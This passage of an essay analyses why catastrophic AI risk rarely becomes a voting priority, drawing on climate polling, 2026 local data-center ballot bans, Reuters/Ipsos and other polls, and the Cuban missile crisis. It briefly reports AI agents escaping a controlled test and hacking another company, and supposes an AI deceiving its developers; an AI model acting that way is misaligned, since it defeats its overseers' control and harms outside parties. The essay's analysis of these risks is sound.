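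Concern about climate change also hasn't made it a leading voting issue. About half of Americans told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about climate change ending the human race, but only 6% of voters in the June 2026 Echelon Insights poll put the environment and climate change in their top two issues. AI was surprisingly close behind at 4%, given that environmental groups have campaigned on climate for decades, although much of the concern about AI is probably about jobs.

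Climate change also shows that people can be politically active and still neglect a problem that worries them. Rendall describes Kari Norgaard's research in a Norwegian town where nearly everyone expressed serious concern about climate change, but most residents did next to nothing about it while working for other causes. Norgaard concluded that a sense of powerlessness explained much of this inaction. A later study of several countries found that weak support for cutting emissions had more to do with doubts that the cuts would work than with unwillingness to make sacrifices. If people feel the same way about AI, louder warnings about extinction may motivate them less than a policy they think could prevent it.

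### How data centers became an issue

Opponents of data centers had policies that voters could understand and apply, such as a local ban, and won 39 of the 41 votes in November 2026. In Reason, Christian Britschgi dates the shift in public opinion to 2026 and calls it a moral panic, a label that partly reflects his dislike of the result.

Opponents may have won so often partly because of where the votes took place. People are more likely to organize a ballot measure in a town where they expect to win, or where a company has just announced a site. But CBS News also found majorities against a new local data center in urban, suburban and rural areas of every state it featured.

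Three features of data centers probably helped turn dislike into political action. Residents can see a data center near them and sometimes hear it. It can also raise their electricity bills, so the harm comes every month and doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Finally, a town can vote to ban data centers, and if the ban holds, residents can see that they got what they asked for.

The vote had some cost. CBS News found earlier in the year that more people expected data centers to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. Many opponents must therefore have been willing to give up some tax revenue for their town, which is more than people give up when they answer a typical poll question about slowing AI.

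An AI catastrophe has none of these features. People can't see it near their homes, and it doesn't raise this month's bills. Local votes are also poorly suited to preventing it, because a dangerous AI system could kill people in a town no matter where it was trained. If a town bans data centers, the company may just build in the next county. Bans would reduce the risk if enough places adopted them to hold back the training of more powerful models, but a voter in any one town has little reason to expect that.

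A statewide ballot measure on advanced AI would supply one of the missing features, a way to vote on the danger without giving up a say on rent. For example, voters could decide whether companies in their state must pass an outside safety test before training more powerful models. They still wouldn't have a building to look at or a bill to complain about.

A separate vote on AI could matter even if AI stayed near the bottom of top-issue polls. Very few voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, yet opponents of the centers won nearly everywhere they got a separate vote. Low priority therefore doesn't always prevent action, and it matters most in elections for Congress or president.

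The record in those elections is mixed. Campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post before the midterms that messages attacking data centers were doing badly with voters. But Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centers a central part of their campaigns. Both are Democrats, and Democrats won by large margins on election night, so they might have won without the issue.

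### Did the summer of 2026 change opinion?

The AI incidents and warnings of summer 2026 should have been a good test of whether news alone can make AI a priority. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, an Anthropic researcher quit over the risk of human extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Major AI companies also called for a slowdown.

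The clearest before-and-after figures come from the Reuters/Ipsos polls in The Straits Times. The share of adults who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on September 20. The September figure had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{3^2+3^2} \approx 4.2\ \text{points}$$

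Opinion could therefore have moved by anything from about 1 point down to 7 points up. The 39% was also the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but that is weaker evidence of a rise than it sounds. If the pollster asked monthly and opinion never changed, the newest of the seven results would still be the highest about one time in seven.

Most people knew the news, since 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. If the 3-point rise was real and came entirely from those people, only about 4% of them moved into the "negative" group. Many more could still move, because half of all adults called AI's effect neither negative nor positive.

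August is a late starting point, however, because the hacking incident had already happened and any alarm it caused could be part of the 36%. The question was also about AI's effect on society so far, and someone could be newly frightened of extinction without thinking AI has done much harm yet.

Other polls don't show a jump in opinion either. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was nearly the same in AP-NORC's late-September poll as in Pew's February poll, and lower than in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Differences between pollsters could hide a modest rise, but the polls would probably have shown a large one.

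No pollster seems to have asked the same question about extinction, or the same top-issue question that includes AI, both before July and after September. In early June, 27% of registered voters told The Argument that extinction was likely, and in October 33% of adults told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that they saw a high risk of it. People may use "high risk" for a smaller chance than "likely", so the 6-point difference doesn't show that concern rose.

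The Argument could settle much of this by repeating its June poll. If it surveyed another 3,008 voters, a rise from 6% to 8% in the share putting AI in their top two would be larger than chance usually produces. The same rise could more easily be chance in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which surveyed 1,277 adults.

### Does it take a crisis?

In The Argument's video discussing its June poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI more salient to the public. "What I worry about is the answer to that question is a crisis," he said. The other view is that political leaders can raise an issue's priority before anything terrible happens.

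The Cuban missile crisis supports both views. In August 1962, less than 2% of answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem concerned Cuba. In September, President Kennedy revealed that Cuba had Soviet antiaircraft missiles and warned Moscow against sending offensive weapons. He later spoke publicly about Cuba again, and the Senate authorized the use of force. By September 20–25, 24% of Americans named Cuba, about a month before Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had installed long-range nuclear missiles there. The share reached 31% just after the United States and the Soviet Union settled the crisis.

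So most of the increase came before the public knew of any nuclear missiles in Cuba, which is good evidence that an issue's priority can rise before the worst of a crisis. But Kennedy's words can't explain all of the increase, because he was pointing to weapons already on the island, and the press was reporting a Soviet military buildup and attacks on Cuba by exile groups.

Leaders also influence what people want done. In September 1962, 22% of Americans wanted the US to keep out of Cuba. In November, after Kennedy had blockaded the island, 3% did, and 38% supported his policies. The missiles, rather than the president, may have changed people's minds, but they could also have made someone who wanted to keep out less confident in a blockade.

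Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis on the nuclear fears of 1983 gives a reason to doubt that publicity is enough to make a worry a political priority. That autumn, scientists publicized nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet, and a large television audience watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States. According to Powell, the public did not see nuclear war as any more imminent afterwards. Both made the consequences more vivid without giving people a new reason to think that a war was about to start.

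The events of 2026 were different, because AI agents really had escaped a test. But politicians didn't respond as they had in 1962. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, called for federal action on AI, but Trump supported fast development and the House was in recess until November. The weak response in the polls therefore shows little about what would happen if a president or a whole party took up the issue.

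If one party campaigned against catastrophic AI risk, it might make the issue a priority for its own voters but lose some of the support for caution that Republicans and Democrats now share. Voters in the two parties differ far more over the importance of climate policy than over the importance of AI.

The attention a crisis brings may not last. The share naming Cuba stayed above 20% through March 1963 but fell to 3% by September. The peaceful ending seems to have left people calmer than before. In September 1961, 53% of Americans expected a world war within five years, and in April 1963, 24% did. An AI incident that companies contain could have the same effect if people take it as proof that the safeguards work.

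People may also draw too narrow a lesson from a crisis. Researchers visited two Illinois towns during and just after the missile crisis. Of the worries people there mentioned from the previous week, 34% were about Cuba, but only 2% were about surviving a war. After an AI attack on a power grid, voters could similarly demand better grid protection and still give little thought to losing control of AI.

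If only a crisis can make catastrophic AI risk a priority, the public will act in time only if a smaller disaster comes first. Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis warned people about nuclear weapons. An AI system able to deceive its developers might cause a catastrophe without any such warning, and leaders who waited for a warning could be too late to prevent it.
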